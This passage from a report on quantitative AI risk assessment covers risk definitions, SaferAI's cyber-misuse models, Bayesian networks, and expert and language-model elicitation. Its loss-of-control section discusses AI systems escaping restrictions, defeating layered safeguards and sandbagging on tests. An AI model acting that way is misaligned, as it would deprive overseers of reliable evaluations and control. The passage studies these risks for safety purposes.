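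A developer can estimate the risk before or after safeguards. The release decision depends on the figure after safeguards, which must allow for the safeguards failing. Suppose a model would cause $2 billion of expected harm without safeguards and $100 million with them, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone steals the model and removes the safeguards. The expected harm is then 0.05 × $2 billion + 0.95 × $100 million, or $195 million, almost twice the figure that assumes the safeguards hold. Publishing both the $2 billion and the $195 million would let readers see how much the risk depends on the safeguards.

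A complete claim might read: "With the planned safeguards, and compared with a world that has only the models already released, this model raises the chance of more than $1 billion in cybercrime damage worldwide over the next twelve months by 0.3 percentage points." Changing any part of that sentence could change the number, so comparing two developers' estimates means little until their definitions match.

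### How often and how sure

Kaplan and Garrick separate two ideas that people usually call probability. Frequency is how often something happens in repeated trials, real or imagined. They use "probability" to mean a measure of how sure someone is. They set the scale with a lottery, so that being 0.632 sure of something means being as sure of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a basket of 1,000. Sixteen years later, Kaplan (1997) sorted out the competing meanings of the word in a table titled "Linguistic Chaos".

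The distinction matters because someone can be unsure of a frequency. Suppose two analysts both put the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack next year at 0.1 per cent. The first is certain that such attacks happen in one year out of 1,000. The second thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they happen in one year out of 100, and a 90 per cent chance that they never happen. If an attack occurs next year, the first will still estimate 0.1 per cent for the year after, while the second will move to 1 per cent. The second also has much more to gain from research. Readers could not see these differences if both analysts published only the 0.1 per cent figure.

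A single number also doesn't show whether the estimate is a median or a mean. Suppose an analyst thinks an attack's yearly frequency is equally likely to be one in 10, one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The median is 0.1 per cent and the mean is about 3.4 per cent, more than thirty times as high. Calculating expected harm requires the mean, but many people asked for a best guess would probably give the median.

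Kaplan and Garrick conclude that describing a risk takes a family of curves rather than a single curve. Each curve shows the exceedance probabilities if one set of frequencies is correct, and the spread between the curves shows how unsure the analyst is. *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations* (Kaplan, 1981) proposes doing the calculation the same way, with a probability distribution in place of each uncertain number.

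The spread would be wide for AI. Touzet and colleagues attribute this to the lack of historical data, outsiders' limited access to the models and the way developers build them. Engineers design an aeroplane part by part, but an AI model is produced by training, and even its developer cannot fully explain how it works. Laboratory tests do not settle how the model will behave elsewhere, and Touzet and colleagues expect this kind of uncertainty to last as long as developers keep building models this way.

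Kaplan and Garrick argue that probability is the tool for handling a lack of data, and that with too little data there is nothing else to use. This is a good reply to people who conclude that AI is too poorly understood for probabilities to be meaningful, but it does not show that anyone's probabilities are accurate.

In Kaplan and Garrick's view, a risk estimate also depends on what the person making it knows. They recall a case in Los Angeles in which someone put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have called it safe to reach in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Similarly, a developer that has seen worrying test results and a regulator that has not can both reason well and reach different estimates, so a published figure should come with the evidence behind it.

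Any list of scenarios will be incomplete. Critics made this point about the Reactor Safety Study, a well-known analysis of American nuclear power, and Kaplan and Garrick accept it. They propose an extra category, with its own probability, for all the scenarios the analysts have not thought of. The fact that nothing in this category has happened yet is evidence about its probability, but weak evidence for a technology as new as AI.

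### Bands that span orders of magnitude

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses wide bands instead of precise estimates. In its method, assessors trace how a model could lead to harm and rate each scenario on two scales. The severity scale has six levels, from at least one death or $10 million of damage to at least 500 million deaths or $400 trillion. The likelihood scale has nine levels, most of which span a factor of ten. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

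On this scheme, risks A and B come out the same:

| Risk | Severity level | Likelihood level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10% chance of $1 billion | 2 ($200 million to $7 billion) | 8 | 5 |
| B: 0.01% chance of $1 trillion | 4 ($40 billion to $35 trillion) | 5 | 5 |

Risk B lies exactly on the boundary between two likelihood levels, and an assessor who rounded down would give it a 4. The final risk level therefore hides the same difference as expected harm, but the separate severity and likelihood levels preserve it. A reader who sees "severity 4, likelihood 5" knows that the scenario is rare and devastating.

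The bands have advantages over a label such as High or Critical. They refer to stated amounts of harm and stated odds, so assessors can use the same scale for cyberattacks and pandemics. Assessors don't have to defend a precise figure that nobody could know. For severe harms (level 3), cutting the likelihood tenfold usually lowers the risk level by one, so large improvements in safety change the rating. For global catastrophes (level 6), lowering the risk level by one often takes a hundredfold cut.

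But the ten risk levels are very coarse. In dollar terms, a level 5 risk can have an expected harm from about $2 million to $35 billion, while a level 4 risk can reach about $3.5 billion. So the levels can rank two risks in the wrong order, as Cox showed for ordinary risk matrices. The severity levels also convert deaths to dollars unevenly, at about $10 million per death on four levels and $1 million or less on the other two.

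The scheme also cannot provide a model's total expected harm. Where several scenarios concern the same part of a model, Wisakanto and colleagues take the highest risk level instead of adding the harms together, so ten scenarios at level 5 still give a 5. When assessors cannot agree, they use the highest estimate that remains after discussion. Both rules make sense for finding the worst dangers and guarding against underestimates.

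The bands lose most of the distinction between how often a harm is expected to occur and how sure the assessor is of that estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands partly to save assessors from having to calculate the uncertainty of every figure, but a band's width is the same whatever the evidence. An assessor who knows a likelihood to within a factor of two and one who could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 may both report level 5, and only the written notes that the scheme requires would show the difference. Wisakanto and colleagues list formal error bars as a subject for future research. Until then, assessors could publish every band they consider plausible. The assessor with little evidence might then report likelihood levels 3 to 6, and a regulator could see that better evidence might change the decision.

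## Modelling the path from an AI capability to harm

A developer needs a risk model to calculate any of these quantities. The most detailed public method comes from SaferAI. Murray and colleagues describe it in general terms, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Analysts pick the scenarios, split each one into factors, estimate the factors for a world without AI, and choose test scores that could indicate how far AI changes them. Specialists then estimate the changes, and a computer simulation combines their estimates.

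### Choosing the scenarios

AI could contribute to cybercrime in far more ways than anyone could model in detail. SaferAI's analysts describe each scenario by who attacks (the actor), whom they attack (the target) and how they do it (the vector). They classify actors on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from amateur hackers (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Their list of targets starts from American and British lists of critical infrastructure, and their list of vectors starts from a study of real incidents. Together, the actors, targets and vectors allow 560 combinations.

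The analysts kept combinations that have been common in the past, that the attacker could realistically carry out, and in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. After they removed near-duplicates, nine remained.

| Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deceptive messages |
| OC2 | The same | Data theft and extortion; theft of login details (two scenarios) |
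| OC3 | The same | Overloading a service with traffic |
| OC3 | Small firms; large firms (two scenarios) | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure sites; large ones (two scenarios) | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Government, defence and communications | Espionage |

The paired scenarios let the analysts check whether AI helps the same attackers take on larger and better-defended victims. For simplicity, all nine models count only economic harm, measured in dollars, although Murray and colleagues accept that attacks on infrastructure can kill people.

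### The risk equation

For each scenario, SaferAI's analysts calculate:

Expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The first two factors together give the number of attacks. The analysts estimate them separately because AI could affect them in different ways, by drawing in people who would not otherwise have tried or by letting existing attackers work faster.

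The probability of success is the most complicated factor, so the analysts split it into stages. They take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network, moving through it and taking data out. A stage goes into the model only if failing at it would stop the attack. If s₁ means success at the first stage, s₂ success at the second, and so on, then:

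P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the probability of passing stage two for attackers who have passed stage one. Since a failure at any stage ends the attack, anyone who has passed stage four has also passed the first three, so a specialist estimating a stage's probability only has to assume success at the stage before it.

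An attacker can complete some stages by more than one route. If the attacker can try two independent routes that each work 30 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 per cent. If trying one route rules out the other, for example because a failed attempt would expose the attacker, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

Suppose 20 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year at an attack with five stages. Each stage succeeds half the time, and each successful attack does $1 million of damage.

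| Case | Attempts | Probability of success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 3.1% | $31 million |
| AI raises two stages from 0.5 to 0.8 | 1,000 | 8% | $80 million |
| AI also doubles the attempts | 2,000 | 8% | $160 million |

The expected harm ends up about five times the baseline, although AI made no difference to three of the five stages. Raising a stage's probability of success from 0.9 to 1 adds only 11 per cent to the expected harm, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies the harm by ten. SaferAI's analysts therefore look for bottlenecks, and mostly don't ask how AI changes a stage that already succeeds at least 85 per cent of the time.

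Errors in the stage estimates multiply in the same way. An analyst who put every stage at 0.6 instead of 0.5 would calculate a baseline success rate of 7.8 per cent, almost the same as the 8 per cent with AI in the example. If the analyst errs by the same proportion with and without AI, the errors cancel in the ratio, so "five times the baseline" can be a more reliable estimate than "$160 million".

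SaferAI's analysts also had to decide how finely to divide an attack. Narrow stages are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But a list of specific routes will miss some that a specialist would allow for in a broader judgement, and specialists who picture different mechanisms can give estimates that don't fit together. The analysts decided against mapping every route through one typical company network, partly because data at that level of detail are sparse and no single network represents all victims.

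In SaferAI's models, each stage of an attack either succeeds or fails, but real attacks can partly succeed. One of SaferAI's reviewers noted that criminals who get about 60 per cent of the data they were after often have enough for extortion.

### The baseline and the benchmarks

In the baseline, attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest test task in the study. Murray and colleagues estimate the baseline from police and government figures, security companies' reports and past cases, mostly from the two or three years before AI was widely used in attacks. One specialist reviews each model.

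The evidence is thin because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. In a ransomware model, analysts estimated a 50 per cent chance that attackers manage to run their own code on a victim's machines, with a plausible range of 20 to 90 per cent, and warned that the source material was weak. Raising that one estimate from the bottom to the top of its range multiplies the expected harm by 4.5.

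Murray and colleagues tested the review by changing three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, and the reasons given for them, before sending it to a specialist. He objected to all three. For the stage above, they had replaced 50 per cent with 85, and he suggested 60. This is some evidence that review catches large errors, but the test involved only one specialist, who knew that the scenario might contain false values and called two of the three only a little high.

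The next step is to choose key risk indicators, the measurements that will stand in for an AI model's effect on each factor. Red-teaming and uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI, are more comprehensive, but they are expensive and apply only to the model tested. The analysts chose benchmarks because developers can run them cheaply on every new model. They wanted realistic tasks that they could rank by difficulty, and top scores well below the maximum. Of 24 cybersecurity benchmarks, they used two:

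- Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions. The analysts rank them by how long the fastest human team took.
- BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. A language model ranked their difficulty in four ways, and a specialist checked part of the combined ranking.

The analysts then measure a model's ability by the hardest task it can reliably solve, and assume that it can solve all the easier ones too. Specialists estimate how a model at that level would change each factor. The assumption about easier tasks is convenient but doubtful. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that AI systems develop unevenly, excelling at some tasks and failing at others in unexpected ways.

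A benchmark can also be a poor match for the factor it is used to estimate. Neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people, which matters greatly in the phishing scenario. SaferAI's analysts assumed that general ability would carry over, so they used a score for breaking software to help predict how well a model writes a fraudulent email. Under this assumption, a persuasive model with mediocre technical skills would look safer than it is.

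Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous capabilities, either by bypassing its safeguards or by modifying a model that anyone can download. Their results are therefore estimates of risk before safeguards. To estimate risk after safeguards, a developer would have to add further factors, such as the share of attackers who get past the model's refusals.

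### Putting defences in the model

Jackson and colleagues, the Berkeley group, propose using Bayesian networks to estimate how close a model is to a risk threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, called nodes. Each node has a few possible states, and the links show which nodes influence which. The analyst supplies the probability of each state given the states of the nodes that feed into it. When new evidence fixes the state of one node, a program recalculates the probabilities of the others. Jackson and colleagues leave open whether to build a network for each class of thresholds or one large network that covers many. They expect early work to produce fairly small networks for a few critical thresholds.

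A small network with invented numbers shows how this works. One node records whether a fraudulent email is written by AI (30 per cent are) and another whether the recipient's employer has a good email filter (60 per cent do). The third records whether an employee opens the email, with these probabilities:

| | Good filter | Poor filter |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written email | 2% | 50% |
| Ordinary email | 1% | 12% |

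Overall, employees open about 10 per cent of the fraudulent emails. If all of the emails become AI-written, the figure rises to 21 per cent, and if every employer then installs a good filter, it drops to 2 per cent. The network can also be used to estimate causes from an outcome. If someone has opened a fraudulent email, there is a 63 per cent chance that AI wrote it and a 92 per cent chance that the filter was poor. An official who can fund only one remedy could use these figures to choose it.

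SaferAI's analysts also draw their models as Bayesian networks, but simpler ones. A benchmark score feeds into each stage, and the specialists' estimates for each stage include the effect of defences rather than showing it separately. Murray and colleagues note that their network can be used to calculate the probability of a successful attack but not, for instance, the chance of success at one stage given success at another. The Berkeley design would allow such calculations but require estimates of many more probabilities.

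Jackson and colleagues use AI-assisted phishing as their case study. They start from a threshold that a model would cross if it changed attackers' methods enough to outpace defenders, or caused a rapid or dramatic shift in the threats people face. They acknowledge that this wording is still vague, and use the network to replace it with measurable factors. On the attackers' side, these include how realistic and well tailored to the victim the messages are, how much of the work is automated and how many messages are sent. Each has a counterpart on the defenders' side. The final node in their illustration is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

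Evidence on phishing shows why the defensive nodes matter. In one experiment, people clicked on 54 per cent of phishing messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages by human experts and far above the 12 per cent for traditional ones. The AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet also detected 97.25 per cent of phishing messages in that study, with no false alarms. A risk model that includes only the attackers would put the risk at 4.5 times its old level. If every employer had a filter that good, people would receive and click on only about 1.5 per cent of the AI-written messages. Neither figure is a forecast, since real filters cost money and attackers will try to evade them. But an analyst's choice of nodes can determine whether AI appears to raise or lower the risk.

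The network is only a sketch. Jackson and colleagues found plenty of relevant information, but no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities. An opened email is also several steps short of a financial loss, so the network would need SaferAI's other factors to produce an expected harm. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a final node could have states such as "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable". That would keep the tiers and report a probability for each, which is more informative than a single label, but someone would still have to define "Intolerable".

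### Starting from the model or from a test result

Wisakanto and colleagues start from the AI system, rather than from attackers and past attacks as SaferAI's analysts do. Their assessors go through a list of the system's "aspects": its capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances (what its set-up allows it to do). For each aspect, they ask what hazards it could create and trace the possible paths to harm in society, working both forward from causes and backward from harms.

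Murray and colleagues then calculate the likelihood of a scenario by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. Probabilities of 90, 20 and 5 per cent would give 0.9 per cent, which the assessor would place in one of the broad bands described earlier.

Wisakanto and colleagues explain why they do not simply adopt the fault trees of nuclear engineering, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. Fault trees combine known failure rates for separate parts, such as the generators and transformers of a power grid. A neural network does not divide into such parts, and an AI system may fail in ways that the tree does not include. Harm can also grow as it spreads from one system to another and through society. SaferAI's equation can account for this growth only in its term for harm per success, and the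 group does not claim that its method suits slow, diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

Starting from the AI system should reveal dangers that have no precedent, but Murray and colleagues think it may leave assessors with an overwhelming number of scenarios to choose from. Assessors could combine the two approaches, using the broad search to find scenarios and SaferAI's more laborious method only for the few that seem most dangerous.

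Luca Righetti's 2025 estimates for biological misuse, which Murray and colleagues summarise, start in the middle of the chain, with a hypothetical test result. Righetti assumes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, then estimates how much this would increase the probability of, for example, an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. Righetti and John Halstead have made similar estimates for computer worms. This approach lets analysts work out what a result would imply for risk before anyone runs the study.

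The effect of a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of students who are capable depends on the starting share. An increase from 1 to 11 per cent multiplies the number of capable students by eleven, while an increase from 40 to 50 per cent adds only a quarter. An elevenfold increase would raise the risk of an epidemic elevenfold only if the newly capable people were as likely as the others to want to cause one and to succeed.

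Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the biological baseline, but the bound is loose. If no such epidemic had occurred in 50 years, a yearly probability of nearly 6 per cent would still be statistically consistent with the record. That is much too high to be useful for setting a limit of, say, one in 10,000.

### Attackers and defenders who adapt

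Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier stages. Suppose an attack has five stages, each of which works 80 per cent of the time against careless targets and 20 per cent of the time against careful ones. If half of all targets are careless, the average for each stage is 50 per cent, and multiplying the five averages gives 3.1 per cent. The true success rate is 16.4 per cent, because nearly all the successful attacks are against careless targets.

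In principle, SaferAI's analysts avoid this error by asking how likely success is at each stage, given success at the one before. In this example, the right answers would be 50, 68, 76, 79 and 80 per cent. But a specialist would have to work out that attackers who reach the fifth stage are mostly attacking careless targets. A specialist who forgot this would underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

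The equation also treats the number of attackers and their chance of success as separate quantities, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people would probably attack if attacks succeeded more often. Suppose an attempt costs a criminal $20,000 and a success earns $400,000. At a success rate of 3.1 per cent, the average attempt earns $12,400, less than it costs. At 8 per cent, it earns $32,000. A rare kind of attack could then become common because it is profitable, and an analyst who had assumed that attempts would double might be wrong by a large factor. SaferAI's specialists are told to consider whether AI will attract new attackers, but they have to rely on judgement because no formula links the factors.

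Lower profits can also drive attackers away. If better defences pushed the success rate back to 3 per cent, many of the new attackers would give up, so harm would fall proportionally more than the success rate. Criminals also change their methods. Murray and colleagues give the example of the Cl0p ransomware group, which used to both encrypt and steal its victims' data and now increasingly only steals it. A model of the older attack would include an encryption stage that the group no longer needs, so analysts will have to keep revising or replacing their models.

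### Missing scenarios and outgrown tests

The nine scenarios cover only part of the total risk from AI-assisted cybercrime. Murray and colleagues wanted to estimate the total, but found that credible estimates needed so much detail that they had to limit what they covered. To compare a single scenario with a limit, they propose scaling the limit down. If the scenario accounted for a tenth of the losses in its category, a limit of $1 billion for the category would become $100 million for the scenario. This works only if AI increases losses from the rest of the category at the same rate.

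The choice of scenarios favours attacks that have happened before. Murray and colleagues admit this bias but defend it for forecasts of up to a year, because they expect entirely new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk in that time. Jackson and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 that makes this defence look weaker. A criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. They conclude that an attacker's skill no longer indicates how complex an attack will be. SaferAI's analysts had relied on skill as an indicator of complexity when they ruled out some combinations as unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure.

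A model can also miss routes within a scenario. Analysts often allow for these with a "leak" term, a small probability that the attack succeeds in a way the model leaves out. SaferAI's analysts set it to zero for simplicity. In the five-stage example, a 1 per cent leak would raise the baseline success rate from 3.1 to 4.1 per cent, or by nearly a third.

SaferAI's simulation models the specialists' uncertainty about average losses, but not random variation from year to year. It therefore estimates the probability that the average yearly loss is above some amount, which is not the exceedance probability. Suppose the specialists all agreed that there was a 1 per cent chance each year of a $100 billion loss. The average yearly loss would be $1 billion with no uncertainty, so the simulation would put the chance of more than $2 billion at zero. Murray and colleagues accept that they probably underestimate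 the risk of rare, very large losses, and recommend modelling it separately.

The benchmarks quickly become too easy. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of the Cybench tasks, and by October 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving more than half. Once models solve every task, the benchmark cannot distinguish a model that barely manages them from a much stronger one. SaferAI's analysts calculated each scenario's risk for a model that just solves every task, but for any more capable model their figure is only a guess at the minimum risk. ExploitBench has the same problem, since Astra scored 100 per cent on it in 2026. Analysts can move to a harder benchmark, but then they have to ask the specialists to re-estimate the affected factors.

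Low scores also do not rule out a dangerous ability because, as Wisakanto and colleagues stress, tests establish only a lower bound on what a system can do. Suppose testers think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and their test would reveal it 70 per cent of the time if it did. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 11 per cent. An analyst who recorded the result as "ability absent" would leave this remaining chance out of the risk estimate.

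### Loss of control

SaferAI's analysts believe their method can also cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control, although they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Loss of control is a new risk with no baseline, and the other inputs to the equation are hard to define because there are no criminals or crime statistics to draw on. Analysts could perhaps count running copies of a system instead of attackers, and occasions when a copy might escape its restrictions instead of attempts, but they would have very few past cases from which to estimate the rates.

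Multiplying the probabilities of each stage is also more error-prone here, because an ability that gets a system past one safeguard may well help it past the next, and a capable system could look for another route when one fails. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

Test scores may also be unreliable because a system might deliberately perform below its true ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect that if analysts added the probability of underestimating a system's ability to their networks, it would outweigh every other factor because it would affect all the scenarios at once.

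Suppose a developer has five safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all five fail together one time in 100,000. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that the system can defeat all five and has hidden this from its testers, the probability that they all fail is about one in 100, a thousand times as high. Almost all of that probability comes from the 1 per cent estimate, which no benchmark or historical record can supply.

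## Eliciting and combining expert judgements

Risk analysts ask specialists for estimates when neither benchmarks nor historical records can supply them. Expert elicitation is a structured way of doing this, with fixed questions, written reasons and a rule for combining the answers. The United States nuclear regulator uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. SaferAI's analysts need it because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, no objective data link a benchmark score to a change in any factor of their risk models. Uplift studies, which test people with and without AI, would be better evidence, but researchers cannot recruit a state's spies as participants.

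### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. Experts first study a question and answer it alone. They then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make experts defend their reasoning, not to reach agreement. Each expert then answers again in private, and the analysts combine these final answers mathematically.

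For each quantity, an expert gives four answers: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two. For example, an expert might put criminals' chance of getting malware to run on a victim's network at 40 per cent, with a plausible range of 25 to 60 per cent and 80 per cent confidence in that range. Overconfident people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Asking for the range first, and then for confidence in it, is meant to reduce this problem.

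SaferAI describes an AI model's ability by the hardest benchmark task it can reliably solve. Murray and colleagues tell the experts that "reliably" means more than 90% of the time. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. They may infer what else such a model could probably do. SaferAI also gives them forecasting advice and simple practice exercises, and brings in "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, to question their reasons.

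### A trial on one step of an attack

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the protocol on a single probability. They asked experts to estimate the chance that a cybercrime group, having used targeted emails to get into the systems of a large American company, would then successfully develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put this at 25 per cent without AI. The experts estimated it again for five hypothetical AI models, each defined by the hardest Cybench puzzle it could solve. In a two-hour online meeting, they spent 15 minutes on each puzzle: seven and a half to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

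SaferAI invited twenty specialists. Eleven accepted and seven answered every question, but SaferAI removed the answers of two who had misread the question. The experts put the chance of success at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

The experts worked in two groups, which came to quite different conclusions. The published answers cover seven people for the first two puzzles and five for the harder ones. Their final answers for the first four puzzles were:

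| Hardest puzzle the AI model can solve | Time taken by fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28%, 29% | 25.5%, 25.5%, 30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35%, 41%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32%, 40%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy to indicate much about real malware development, which involves many interconnected problems. It also thought that few people know how to use a language model well for such work. One member of group B admitted they could not solve the fourth puzzle in four hours, but still settled on an estimate of 33 per cent.

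The discussions may have widened the gap between the groups. On the fourth puzzle, group A's answers changed from 40, 55 and 60 per cent to 55, 60 and 60, while group B's changed from 32 and 35 per cent to 33 and 33. The experts moved towards those they had talked to, so their final answers were closer to two independent opinions than five. Five people are too few to show how often this happens, but treating their final answers as independent would overstate the evidence.

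Discussion helped clear up misunderstandings. One expert first estimated 75 per cent for the easiest puzzle, three times the baseline, and lowered it to 30 per cent after the discussion. Others asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve the puzzle every time or had done so only once. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

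Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of this kind would not settle the disagreement. The two groups had the same information about what the AI model could do but disagreed about what that meant for real attacks. Uplift studies on realistic tasks would leave less for experts to infer.

### Nine experts and a whole scenario

In its larger study, SaferAI covered every factor in one of its nine cyber scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario has ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, then revise them after an online discussion. The process took about eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

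That is very little money for a company that trains advanced AI models. It is harder to find people who know both AI and cyberattacks well and can spare the time. The pool seems to be small, since three named participants in the first workshop are co-authors of the later study. If every developer wanted such estimates for every release, they would often be asking the same specialists.

The nine experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. As the imaginary AI model became more capable, their disagreement about quantities grew, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly the same. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, while a number of attackers has no such limit. If two experts put the probability of one stage of an attack at 50 and 60 per cent, their estimates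 of expected harm differ by a fifth. If they put the number of criminal groups at 20 and 200, the estimates differ tenfold.

Some answers suggest that people lose track during such a long exercise. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI capability on one factor.

Murray and colleagues also examined whether experts became less certain when they disagreed with the others. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's range and the distance of the expert's best guess from the group's average. A correlation near 1 means the expert gave wider ranges when further from the group, and one near 0 means there was no such pattern. The nine correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

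A low score is only weak evidence of overconfidence. An expert who knows something the others don't has good reason to give a narrow range far from the average. The measure also leaves out the fourth answer, so an expert who kept the same range but lowered their stated confidence would seem not to have reacted. As Murray and colleagues point out, the whole group could also be far from the truth.

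### Language models as estimators

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the human panel with Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The analysts used another language model to write profiles of five fictional specialists, one of whom leads a red team, a group that attacks its clients' networks to test them. Claude answered each question once for each profile. The analysts instructed it to describe what an AI model able to solve the benchmark task could do, propose a range, check the range for over- and underconfidence, compare it with real-world experience, and then give a final estimate. They dropped the second round because it had made little difference to the quality of the estimates in early experiments.

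SaferAI compared the language model's estimates for the ransomware scenario with those of the human experts. The model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away, but its quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Three of the four factors in the risk equation are quantities. If all three were 70 per cent lower, the model's risk estimate would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent, of the human estimate, even if every probability matched. The actual gap in the estimated increase in risk was more than tenfold in some comparisons.

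The five simulated specialists agreed with one another more than the human experts did. That could reflect genuine agreement, but it may be because one language model wrote all five answers. The language model sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI model, although it was told that the more capable model could do everything the weaker one could. Human experts became more uncertain about the effects of AI models that did not yet exist, whereas the language model's uncertainty showed no clear pattern.

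In SaferAI's consistency checks, the estimates generally rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task and responded sensibly when the analysts changed the attacker's skill or the victim's defences. When the analysts described the same AI models by their scores on two different benchmarks, the estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. These checks rule out some kinds of failure, but they don't establish that the estimates are accurate.

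In earlier experiments, the language model's estimates and reasons had resembled those of the more cautious human experts. The first workshop did not resolve the dispute between its two groups, and using the model for eight scenarios probably built the cautious group's view into all of them. One cybersecurity expert checked all the model's estimates of AI's effect for implausible values, but a reviewer is less likely to notice a moderate bias in every estimate.

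SaferAI also used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench to define the capability of current AI, so the model was partly estimating its own usefulness to criminals. Nothing in the study suggests that this distorted the results, but a developer that used its own model to estimate that model's risk would need someone outside the company to check the answers.

### Turning answers into a distribution

SaferAI's analysts turn each set of four answers into a probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely the expert considers each possible value. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, which always lies between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. For quantities they use the PERT distribution, which has a lower limit a, a most likely value m and an upper limit b. Its mean is:

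Mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If an expert thinks 20 is the most likely number of criminal groups and the curve's limits are 10 and 60, the mean is 25. A computer chooses the limits to fit the expert's stated confidence, rather than using the lowest and highest values the expert gave. If the expert is only 80 per cent sure of a range, the curve extends beyond it.

Analysts cannot calculate the expected harm by multiplying the experts' best guesses, because people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value rather than the mean. In this example the mean is 25 per cent higher. If the same were true of all three quantities in the risk equation, multiplying the best guesses would give only about half the expected harm.

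The analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, puts the values into the risk equation and records the result. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution of expected yearly harm. Analysts can read off its mean, its median or the share of results above a given amount.

In each repetition, the computer picks one expert at random and uses only that expert's distributions. Here is an invented example of why this matters:

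| | Criminal groups | Attempts per group per year | Average loss per attempt | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10 | 10 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Expert 2 | 100 | 100 | $100,000 | $1 billion |

Sampling one expert at a time gives an average of about $500 million. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be 55 × 55 × $55,000, or about $166 million, and three quarters of the repetitions would combine the two experts' views in a way that neither believes. An expert who expects many attackers may well also expect them to be busy and successful, and sampling one expert at a time preserves that connection.

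Multiplying uncertain factors can also produce a lopsided distribution. For example, an analyst might think that each of an attack's six stages is equally likely to have a success rate of 10 or 90 per cent, independently of the others. The average success rate is then 50 per cent for each stage and about 1.6 per cent for the whole attack. But only 7 of the 64 combinations give a rate above 1.6 per cent, and the median is 0.07 per cent. The analyst could truthfully report both that the attack's success rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 and that its average success rate is 1.6 per cent.

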